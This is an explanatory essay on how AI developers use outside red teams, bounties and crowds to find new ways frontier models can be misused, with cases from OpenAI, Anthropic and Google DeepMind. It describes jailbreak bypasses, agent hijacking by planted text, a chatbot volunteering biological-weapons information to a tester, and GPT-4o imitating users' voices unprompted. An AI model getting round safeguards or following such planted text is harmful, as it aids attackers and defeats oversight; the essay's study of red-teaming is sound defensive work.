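# Using outside red teams to find new ways of misusing frontier AI

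## What outside red-teaming for misuse is

In outside red-teaming for misuse, people who do not work for an AI developer look for ways that someone with bad intentions could use its system. It is one part of red-teaming, the practice of having people act as adversaries against a system to find out how it can fail or be abused. AI developers red-team their language models and image generators before release, and often continue afterwards. The outsiders they bring in for part of this work include biologists, security researchers, lawyers, speakers of languages that nobody on the staff knows, and sometimes anyone who signs up. One reason to involve them is that a developer can test only for the harms it has thought of, and other people may think of more.

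Definitions of red-teaming are loose. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses the term for any structured exploration of a new system's risks, by people or by AI. *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses it about as broadly and includes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one language model wrote the questions that provoked another. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the meaning is still unclear because the practice is still taking shape. When thinking about outsiders, it is more useful to define a *red team* narrowly, as a group of people who play the part of an adversary.

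Suppose a school wants its homework assistant to explain things but refuse to write graded essays. Before term starts, four teachers test it by pretending to be lazy pupils. They are the red team. A pupil who wants marks without work, gets the assistant to write his essay and hands it in has followed a *misuse route*, which is a path from a harmful aim, through the system's help, to a real harm, in this case an undeserved grade. If the assistant refuses at first but some odd wording gets it to write the essay, that wording is a *bypass*, which most people in the field call a jailbreak.

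Bypasses and misuse routes are different things, though people tend to lump them together. If the school had never forbidden essays, the pupil would have had his route without needing a bypass. A bypass can also lead nowhere, as when the essay is full of invented quotations from a book the teacher knows by heart. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point about much graver harms in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum collection. It argues that one alarming output does no damage by itself, and that a model adds to national security risks only if it gives precise and reliable information across a whole range of tasks. A transcript of a successful bypass is therefore fairly weak evidence that a misuse route exists. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports a related distinction among security specialists, some of whom reserve "red-teaming" for modelling an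 adversary and mapping what that adversary could exploit, and call the hands-on search for holes in a computer system "penetration testing".

### Who counts as an outsider

"Outsider" can mean someone who does not work for the developer, a newcomer with no experience in the kind of harm being tested, or an unbriefed tester, who has not been told which harms or attack paths the organisers have in mind. The argument for each is different. Someone whose salary does not depend on the launch has less reason to go easy on the product. A newcomer may not share specialists' assumptions about what is worth trying. An unbriefed tester cannot simply work down the organisers' list. People who talk about "fresh eyes" tend not to distinguish these qualities, although many testers have only one of them.

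Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with outside biosecurity experts. Together they first settled which threats mattered most, which obstacles stand in the way of somebody trying to do harm, and which tasks would show that a model could help overcome them. The experts then probed the model for those threats. Anthropic taught them how to get round its safeguards and gave them a private interface without the monitoring that covers its public products. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, Anthropic insists on a well-defined research plan for such work. A virologist contracted on these terms is an outsider only in that she is not an employee. She knows the field and exactly what the organisers are worried about, and may have helped to write it down.

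A retired bus driver who tries out a model at a public event, with no instructions beyond "see what you can get it to do", would clearly be an outsider, but he might not be useful. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events, treats the choice of participants as one of the method's open questions.

A developer's own staff can also test a model without being told what to look for. In October 2022 Microsoft got access to GPT-4, then an unreleased language model from OpenAI, and had more than 20 of its own specialists in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields probe it. According to Microsoft's account in the Frontier Model Forum collection, this round was open-ended and aimed to find as many risks and failures as possible. The specialists were outsiders to OpenAI, but they worked for the company that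 was going to build Bing Chat on the model. In a later round, more than 50 employees worked from a list of the risks found in the earlier testing and still found new ones.

When outside testers find something unexpected, the cause may be their independence, their inexperience, or their freedom to explore, which a company could also give its own employees. If an exercise varies all three at once, no one can tell from it which of them mattered.

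### What counts as new

The least novel kind of finding is a new way to get around the defences against a known harm. The school has already forbidden essays, and a teacher finds another wording that gets one written. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on the company's own practice, describes a similar case with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Red teamers found a class of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system. The finding was useful, but sexually explicit images had been on the list of harms from the start.

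A finding is more novel when a tester discovers a new way to cause a known kind of harm. The school knows that pupils may cheat, but it has not considered that a pupil might buy an essay elsewhere and then have the assistant produce notes and rough drafts as false evidence that he wrote it. A filter that looks for requests to write essays would not catch this, because the pupil never makes one. Patching a bypass would not solve the problem, so the school has to reconsider what the assistant should help with.

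Testers may also find a new kind of harm. Suppose the assistant remembers conversations across the class, and a pupil works out from its answers which classmates are struggling, and torments them. The school had planned for dishonesty but not for bullying. No rule forbids what the assistant did, so it isn't clear that it malfunctioned. OpenAI faces this problem after a campaign, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The company has to work out which of the testers' examples fall under an existing policy, and where none applies, it must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

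The borders between these grades depend on how broadly the developer drew its categories. A school with "misuse of pupils' data" on its list would file the bullying case as a new route. The grades are close to a distinction in OpenAI's overview, where a diagram separates issues, examples of those issues, and attacks that elicit them. An attack roughly corresponds to a bypass, and a new issue to a new kind of harm. An "example" matches a new route less well, since an instance of bad output is not yet a route to harm.

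OpenAI credits people with finding all of these. It credits automated red-teaming, in which a model generates the attacks, mainly with producing examples and attacks in bulk. In 2024 it found that automated methods tended to repeat known strategies or to come up with original ones that failed. If that still held, human outsiders would be useful mostly at the top of the scale. But it may no longer hold, because OpenAI was already using a language model to brainstorm attackers' goals in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

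### The voice that nobody asked for

OpenAI's own example of a novel risk, a model imitating its user's voice, fits none of the three grades neatly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can take in speech and answer aloud. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of it between early March and late June of that year. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and stress test the safeguards. On rare occasions during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In a recording that accompanies the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for GPT-4o, the model bursts out "No!" mid-reply and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the red teamer's.

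No one had tried to make this happen. OpenAI connects some of the instances with short, often inaudible voice messages, such as those a user sends when coughing or talking to the model hands-free in a noisy car. Spoken conversation takes more turns than typing, and more of those turns arrive cut off or garbled. The finding was not a bypass, because no one had used a clever input to defeat a safeguard.

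The finding was partly new. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, its earlier speech synthesis system, that people could deliberately clone a voice and use it for impersonation and fraud. The testing showed that cloning could also happen without anyone intending it. Strictly speaking, the finding was therefore not a misuse route, since it didn't begin with someone who had a harmful aim. It was still an unlisted risk, and a tester whose only task was to beat the safeguards would have had little reason to record it.

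To remedy this, OpenAI trained the model on a handful of preset voices, made with voice actors, and added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and cuts it off if the voice strays from the preset one. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but about 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. OpenAI concedes that these false alarms end some conversations unnecessarily.

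### What developers want from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues name four goals for external red-teaming. The voice case illustrates the first, *discovery of novel risks*. The second, *stress testing mitigations*, means looking for inputs that evade the safeguards, as with DALL-E. The third, *augmenting risk assessment with domain expertise*, brings in knowledge that the staff lack. For instance, scientists helped judge how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The fourth, *independent assessment*, makes the results easier to trust because outsiders have fewer real or perceived conflicts of interest.

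Only discovery is specifically about novelty. The new things that stress testing finds are mostly bypasses to harms already on the list. Expertise is harder to classify. Much of its value lies in judging outputs correctly, since a layperson cannot tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible, but the same knowledge might also let a specialist see a route that nobody else would notice. Independent assessment does not depend on novelty, and an outsider who confirmed everything the developer already believed would still fulfill its purpose.

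The goals also call for different people. Testers must work outside the developer if the goal is independence, and must already know the subject if it is expertise. Ahmad and colleagues write that for discovery, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore as they choose, while more structured testing fixes the domains and threats in advance. A single campaign can pursue all of these goals, as the one for GPT-4o did. More than 100 outsiders took part in that campaign, but the total doesn't show how much of their time they spent looking for unforeseen problems.

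### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the American military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. These red teams consisted of a force's own members acting as the enemy. The idea then spread to computer security. The US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to test their systems in much the same way. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018),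 an early report on how people might abuse AI, recommended red-teaming by "security experts and/or members of the organization", but did not require that anyone come from outside.

Outside red-teaming began in earnest in early 2022, when OpenAI had external experts test DALL-E 2. That August the company began recruiting 41 researchers and professionals, in fields from nuclear risk to education, to test GPT-4, and it summarized their findings in the GPT-4 system card in 2023. The same year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever, and a US executive order on AI officially defined red-teaming. Government institutes for AI safety, including Britain's and Japan's, set out their own approaches to testing in 2024. Public contests have become a business, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*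 (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts that Microsoft has set up to spot emerging risks. In late 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal systems, partly to uncover failures that it "may not have anticipated". These evaluators examine whether the models do what their developer intends, rather than how people might misuse them.

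According to Majumdar and colleagues, red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking that questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone had built anything, but AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in finished models. In terms of the grades of novelty, their complaint is that the field collects bypasses and neglects the other grades. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a similar criticism from a computer security perspective, arguing that AI red teams should also test the non-AI parts of a system, where security red teams have more practice. Both criticisms apply with some force to misuse, because misuse also depends on things outside the model, including what the person does after the chat ends.

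People who search for new ways to misuse AI end up knowing the ones they find. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said afterwards (*Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons*, SFist, 2026). This is one man's impression, and it does not show that the company's own staff would have missed what he saw. But it does show that a search can give someone outside the company information that even a specialist was not looking for. Relman is presumably a safe person to have it. With more testers, looser instructions and published results, the information spreads further and becomes an information hazard,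 a risk that comes from spreading true information. Whether outside red-teaming is worthwhile depends on whether outsiders find what insiders miss and whether their search informs attackers.

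## Who is recruited and what they are paid to find

What outside red teams find depends on who they are and what they are paid to look for. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the early Claude models, and found three types of team: specialists hand-picked from inside or outside the developer, crowds of online task workers or people attending a live event, and language models acting as attackers.

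Crowds had a time limit per person or per task, and could reach the model only through its programming interface. Specialists had more time and computing power, and some got a version of the model without safeguards. Because the crowds were short of time, they mostly went for harms that were easy to produce, and the researchers warn that harder ones may have gone completely untested. Automated attackers also miss some harms, because the classifiers that score their attempts are trained on existing collections of offensive replies, which cover only certain kinds of offence.

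Developers now also keep lists of trusted experts, hire testing firms, work with government institutes and offer bounties, which are payments for each valid finding that meets published rules.

### Specialists and testing firms

The simplest way to recruit specialists is to invite them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. According to the system card, an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI chose the testers' fields partly from risks already observed in AI systems and partly from areas where user interest was growing. It then looked for people with research or work experience in those fields.

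Someone recruited for her expertise in one field will probably look for ways to misuse the model that draw on that field. A tax lawyer, for example, will think of shell companies before fake restaurant reviews. She is less likely to try a method that combines several fields, or one so crude that nobody specializes in it. She may at least have time to explore her own field in depth, as Anthropic's biosecurity experts did over six months.

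OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes another use of specialists, called subject-matter expert probing. A panel of specialists made up their own biological scenarios, from start to finish, and tried them on a helpful-only model, one trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and use a terminal, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

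OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which it sees as stress testing particular safeguards. But specialists who write their own scenarios have more room to find a new misuse route than testers who only attack safeguards. The exercise is weakest where specialists have to imagine a novice. They know which steps are difficult, but they can't easily forget what they know, and they may guess badly what a beginner would ask or where he would give up. Giving real beginners a model that answers everything about biology would be risky, so an imagined novice may be the best OpenAI could do. The novice's score is still an expert's opinion, and isn't evidence of what real novices would come up with.

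Finding new people for every model is slow, so developers keep some on call. OpenAI has a Red Teaming Network, which Ahmad and colleagues cite as a source of individual experts, and a separate list of trusted testers for biology. Microsoft's alliance of universities and regional experts is another standing group. Repeat testers get better at drawing out what a model can do. They probably also learn which kinds of reports the developer acts on, and after a few campaigns they may stop writing other kinds. They are still outsiders in that someone else employs them, but they are in effect briefed on what the developer wants, even if nobody gives them instructions.

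When a developer works with a testing firm or non-profit, it chooses the organisation and the organisation chooses the people. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. The organisations it has worked with include METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, SecureBio, which has a test of virology skills, and the security firm Irregular. The subject of each assessment is fixed, though OpenAI describes the work as open-ended because the outside teams apply their own methods. A firm contracted to assess cybersecurity will report on cybersecurity, and if it runs a ready-made test, it will learn how well the model does on that test. Its staff are more likely to find a new kind of misuse when they notice something odd and have spare time to investigate it.

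OpenAI offers all of its outside red-teaming firms compensation, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, although some decline on principle. It also promises that payment never depends on the results, so a firm that spends a week on an idea that fails is still paid.

Besides money, testers get early access to models. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this can give them an unfair advantage, since many have research or business interests of their own. A tester who hopes to be invited to the next campaign also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if someone else pays her salary.

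### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

Governments choose the staff of their own institutes, so a developer cannot pick a lenient tester there. OpenAI says it works with Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it lists them apart from the assessors it pays. Such institutes can test successive models, and their staff may know things about real attackers that no private firm does. Presumably they look hardest for routes that worry a state, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A national security team would be unlikely to spend a month on whether a jealous man can use a chatbot to track down a former girlfriend, although that is also misuse.

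A newer idea is to put outsiders inside the company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI later made an agreement that gives four outside evaluators this kind of access, though not to look for misuse.

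The independence of embedded evaluators depends on who selects them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. OpenAI's existing terms for contracted assessors are not entirely reassuring. Those assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract clause it has published requires written approval and lists no grounds for refusal. A second excerpt is more generous and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the publicly released version of a model. That exception wouldn't help embedded evaluators much, because they would mostly see things that nobody outside the company can.

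A fresh perspective is harder to protect by contract. Imagine that the school with the homework assistant gives an outside inspector a desk in the staff room. He sees the complaints, the logs and the near misses, and may notice in them a trick that no visitor would have found in a day. But by Christmas he eats lunch with the teachers and shares their worries, so even if he is still honest, he no longer sees the school as an outsider would. The school could replace him every few months, but it would have to teach each successor how everything works. An embedded evaluator seems well placed to check whether a company is telling the truth about its tests, but less well placed to think of a harm that nobody there has considered, and increasingly so the longer the evaluator stays.

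### Crowds

Crowdwork brings in many people whom no organiser would have thought to invite, and it produces a large number of attacks. One exercise on an early Claude model led to a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, including hourly rates, but did not disclose what specialist teams cost, so the two cannot be compared on price.

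In the exercises that the Carnegie Mellon researchers examined, such a crowd was not the best source of unlisted routes, despite containing the most kinds of people. Some participants kept returning to the same sort of harm because it was easy to get. This does not show that newcomers lack ideas, because these participants were both inexperienced and in a hurry, and anyone who has to produce something harmful before time runs out will try an insult before a complicated fraud. A crowd that had a week, and a reason to try something difficult, might do quite differently.

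### Who is missing

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the first large cohort it recruited, for GPT-4, reflected a bias towards particular educational and professional backgrounds, such as advanced degrees or industry experience. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. OpenAI thought this probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its approach likely favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

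The last admission, of selection bias, matters most to anyone who hopes to discover new harms. The way organisers choose testers affects what the testers report. If a company invites five chemists and no locksmiths, its report will be full of chemistry and will not mention locks, and a reader might conclude that locks are safe. To avoid that mistake, the reader would need to know who took part and what they tried, as well as what they found.

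The bias starts before anyone is invited, when the developer chooses which areas to test. Ahmad and colleagues write that the developer's own staff generally make the first choices, because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outsiders may then refine or broaden the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Both choices were sensible, but they meant that OpenAI recruited outsiders for subjects its staff had already thought of, which is a problem if the purpose is to find risks the staff have missed.

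Recruiting more widely does help. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed some of the GPT-4 testers, including Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher who used prompts in English and Farsi to look for gender, racial and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. A team that read only English could not have done the Farsi testing. By 2024, for GPT-4o, OpenAI had testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, a much better geographic spread than in 2022. These figures give little information about class or occupation, though, and a group from that many countries could still all have doctorates.

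### Expert judges or more kinds of people

There is also a good argument for recruiting more narrowly. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an output is. A layperson could tell that an early model's instructions were nonsense, but perhaps only a few hundred people would notice a slight mistake in a strong model's fluent, detailed answer to a virology question. The same people would be needed to confirm that an answer is both correct and dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues add that stronger safeguards may take more effort to get round. Both trends are reasons to recruit skilled testers who have plenty of time.

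This argument is persuasive about judging outputs, but less so about thinking of things to try. Different people can do the two jobs. In the school, only a teacher who knows the book would recognise the invented quotations, but any pupil could have thought of faking rough drafts. An organiser could let newcomers propose routes and ask specialists whether those routes would work, or put both in one group, as RAND has done. The drawback is that specialists would spend many expensive hours on ideas that turn out to be worthless.

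The value of recruiting testers from varied backgrounds probably depends on the harm. A newcomer who does not understand a model's answer about virology cannot ask a good follow-up question, so she will make little progress on her own. With harassment, petty fraud or propaganda, she can understand everything the model writes, and she may know the victims' lives better than a specialist does. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying a team's education, age, gender, location and languages as well as its professions. If a developer can afford only one kind of tester for each harm, it should hire experts for catastrophic harms that require technical knowledge and people from a much wider range of backgrounds for everything else.

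### What OpenAI's bounties pay for

The organiser of a bounty decides in advance which findings to pay for, and testers decide whether to look for them. OpenAI runs several bounties, which people often confuse.

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns the reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent biology bounty, July 2025 | Invited testers and approved applicants | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000, or $10,000 for doing it with several prompts |
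| GPT-5 biology bounty, September 2025 | Same | Same, without triggering moderation | Same |
| GPT-5.5 biology bounty, April 2026 | Same | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, then $50,000 from July 2026 |
| Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | The public | A reproducible flaw that an attacker could abuse, with a clear remedy | Up to $7,500 |
| Security Bug Bounty, November 2026 | The public | A vulnerability in OpenAI's own infrastructure or products | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |

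The biology bounties are contests to find a universal bypass, a single input that defeats the safeguards on every question in a set. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red-teaming, security or chemical and biological risk to apply with a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept nearly the same rules, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, dropped the prize for using several prompts and accepted only attacks on the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, doubled the prize and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope at the end of that month.

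All of this is a reasonable way to find out whether a defence has a hole, but a poor way to find new misuse routes, because OpenAI has already written the questions. If a biologist in the programme realises that the model would help with something dangerous that none of the five questions covers, her discovery doesn't count as a win, or even as one of the "partial wins" for which OpenAI may give smaller awards at its discretion.

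The prize structure narrows the field further. In each of the three original contests, the top prize went only to the first success. Suppose 50 equally able teams enter, with a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. Ignoring partial awards, each team can expect to win $25,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50, or $250, on average. Doubling the prize for a single winner would raise this to $500. Few people would do weeks of original work for that. They can't easily build a reputation on the work either, because the non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. The contest probably appeals most to people who already have a promising bypass from earlier work.

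OpenAI (2026) introduced its public Safety Bug Bounty to identify "AI abuse and safety risks" that are not ordinary security vulnerabilities, but most of the problems it lists would harm users or OpenAI itself. Testers can report ways to hijack an agent, an AI product that acts on a user's behalf, by placing text where the agent will read it, so that it leaks the user's data or does something harmful. They can report agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale or cause some other plausible and material harm. They can also report leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions. The list hardly covers people using ChatGPT to hurt somebody else, which is what most people mean by misuse.

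Bypasses alone are out of scope, as are content policy breaches with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Agent hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every issue must also be consistently reproducible, arise from a design or implementation problem in an active product, and come with clear steps to address it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500, for high-severity issues.

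A reproducibility rule makes sense for hijacking, where a test that fails nine times in ten may be a fluke, but it can be misleading for misuse. A swindler who gets a usable answer on one attempt in ten can ask ten times, if retrying is easy and nobody stops him. If the attempts are independent, he has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). OpenAI states its 50% threshold only for hijacking, but the general requirement for consistent behaviour could also count against a misuse finding that reproduces only occasionally.

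### A route with no discrete fix

A tester might find that a chatbot will help someone fake rough drafts of a report. A person who copied the report could then use the drafts as proof that he wrote it. An honest writer might make any of the same requests, such as asking for help with notes, and a model that refused that help would be useless to students.

The biology programme does not cover this. It isn't on the Safety Bug Bounty's list either, because it isn't an attack on someone's agent, a leak or a way round an account ban. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The tester would struggle to meet either condition, because the person harmed is the original author, who may never have used ChatGPT, and there is no discrete step to recommend. The tester could suggest that OpenAI rethink how its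 models help with drafts, but ITPro reported that the company told applicants it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

The tester is also likely to earn nothing if he reports his new misuse route to the security programme instead. In rules that predate the safety bounty, OpenAI explained that problems with a model's behaviour are not individual bugs that someone can directly fix, and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report them through a feedback form, without payment, but left open the possibility of rewarding academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

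OpenAI has reason to be strict, because anyone can imagine a bad use of a chatbot, and a company that paid for each new one would receive thousands of reports, many written by chatbots. The open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable reports, some AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Asking for a reproducible flaw and a fix keeps out most unreliable reports, but also the findings that would force a developer to reconsider what its product should do.

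Some bounties work differently. Ahmad and colleagues mention Twitter's 2021 public challenge, which offered bounties for finding bias in the company's algorithms, a problem that rarely has one discrete fix. OpenAI's one-off contest on its gpt-oss models came closer to rewarding novelty, whereas the contests run by the testing company Gray Swan mostly concern bypasses. But a contract that pays for time is a better deal than OpenAI's permanent bounties for anyone who wants to search for unlisted routes without knowing whether any exist.

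### Bounties on the company's own systems

The largest rewards are in OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, which has little to do with misuse. According to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*, it covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and products. These flaws harm OpenAI or its customers, and an attacker can exploit them without prompting a model. OpenAI raised the maximum for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. It increased the rewards again in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports a basic reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT. The $172,000 in the headline (exactly $171,925) is an example of what a researcher could earn, and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone.

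In the same month, OpenAI hired an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, to help test its infrastructure. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* presents this as a way to add fresh perspectives. Those perspectives are on how to break into OpenAI, but they may still matter indirectly for misuse, since a thief who stole a model could run it without the company's safeguards.

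In one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click used to earn $6,500 and would now earn $51,577 with bonuses, almost seven times the maximum payout from the Safety Bug Bounty. The difference is large enough that people who are good at both kinds of work, and need the income, will look for account takeovers.

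## What testers are told and what they can use

Two testers with the same training and pay will search in different places if one gets a list of harms and the other gets only a password. Organisers control where testers search by setting the brief, meaning the instructions and background they give testers, and access, meaning the model version, tools and time testers have.

### What goes into a brief

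According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's instructions may describe the model, its known abilities and limitations, its existing safeguards, the interface, the priority risk areas and how to write up results. A structured brief may add threat models, accounts of who might attack and what they would want. Some organisers also advise testers on how to attack, as Anthropic did when it taught biosecurity experts to get round its safeguards.

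Describing the system to testers mostly widens their search, because people rarely think of misusing an ability they have never heard of. A teacher who doesn't know that the school's homework assistant remembers conversations across the class is unlikely to wonder whether a bully could exploit that. A list of limitations mostly narrows the search. If the school tells testers that the assistant is bad at chemistry, they probably won't test it on chemistry, and the school won't find out that an update has made it good at the subject.

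Testers who are told about the safeguards don't have to rediscover them, and a shrewd tester may use the information to look for harms that no safeguard covers. But most testers who know about a safeguard will try to get around it, so a brief that dwells on safeguards will probably lead them to report bypasses instead of such harms.

Priority harms are meant to narrow the search, and threat scenarios narrow it further by fixing who the attacker is and what he wants before testing starts. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area with questions about who might be at risk and from whom, and they want testers to help shape those questions. Questions leave testers more room than scenarios do. For example, one of OpenAI's sample questions on cybersecurity is where the model would change the speed, cost or expertise that an attack requires, and a tester could answer with an attack that nobody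 at OpenAI had imagined. But the next question mentions spear phishing and bug finding, and many testers will presumably start with those.

Advice on getting past the safeguards helps newcomers who would otherwise spend their whole session getting refusals, but it also leads everyone to exploit the same weakness. An organiser who can switch the safeguards off avoids both problems, and does not have to describe a bypass in a document that might leak.

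The reporting form affects what organisers hear about. OpenAI usually asks testers for the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a risk level and the reasons for that rating, which makes it easy to turn findings into automated tests. But fixed categories work badly for unexpected findings. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's early models with a set of 20 topic tags, and often resorted to "Other". GPT-4o's imitation of its user's voice would also have been awkward to enter on a form built around prompts and categories, since no user had requested it. An open text box for unusual findings would take almost no effort to add.

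### Open-ended or structured

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* says that specific instructions bias testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while a lack of instructions makes the exercise less useful for finding risks that matter in the real world. None of the six exercises it compares gave a crowd both an open-ended brief and generous resources. The paper suggests that this combination might produce more variety, provided that specialists then evaluate the results.

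An open-ended brief doesn't guarantee that testers will find new kinds of misuse either. OpenAI's open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its defences against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images, but any company that makes an image generator would already have had all three on its list of risks.

The best-documented example of testers being given loose instructions comes from the work behind Anthropic's public dataset of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told them to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and showed them a short list of example topics. The workers had to avoid obvious profanity, stick to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before they began, but otherwise they could do as they liked.

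The crowdworkers produced some surprises, including a small cluster of clever attempts to draw out misinformation. Some also reused a template, asking for an insult that began with one letter and then for the same thing with another. The researchers attribute this to pay, because most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could earn more by hurrying. The repetition is therefore weak evidence against open-ended briefs. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results reflect fewer people than the size of the crowd suggests.

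Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet the researchers found no attempt by the crowd to get malicious code out of them. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had wanted to encourage creativity by prescribing less, and they concluded that "it is unclear how to strike the right balance." Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowd's work. Most people don't know about a new ability at first, as was once true of chatbots' ability to program, and during that period unbriefed testers are likely to miss it.

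Google DeepMind went to the other extreme and gave its testers very specific instructions. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Software wrote the instructions by filling in a template with up to five settings, most of them chosen at random: the rule the model should break, how hard the tester should push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. One tester might have been told to draw out a stereotype about Black women while posing as someone who wanted entertainment.

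The researchers then compared these conversations with the Anthropic dataset, with attacks from the 2023 DEF CON event, where the instructions were also looser, and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model misbehaved. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to place similar ones close together on a map, and divided the map into 20 clusters by subject. The shares below are their counts divided by each source's total.

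| Share of conversations | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In that source's three largest clusters | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |
| On crime, malicious acts, drugs or explosives | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| On software or image analysis | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The abstract of *STAR* claims improved coverage, but the caption to the map says only that coverage and clustering were similar under structured and loose instructions. The top row of the table supports the caption. Weidinger and colleagues' claim that structure lets organisers choose which topics testers cover is better supported. They aimed at stereotypes and hate speech, and their largest clusters were about gender and race.

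That supports using a structured brief to test for a known problem, but gives little reason to use one for discovery. The share of conversations about crime, drugs and similar topics was over six times as large among Anthropic's loosely briefed testers as among the STAR testers. To learn about misuse with a structured brief, Google DeepMind would have had to think of the relevant rules first.

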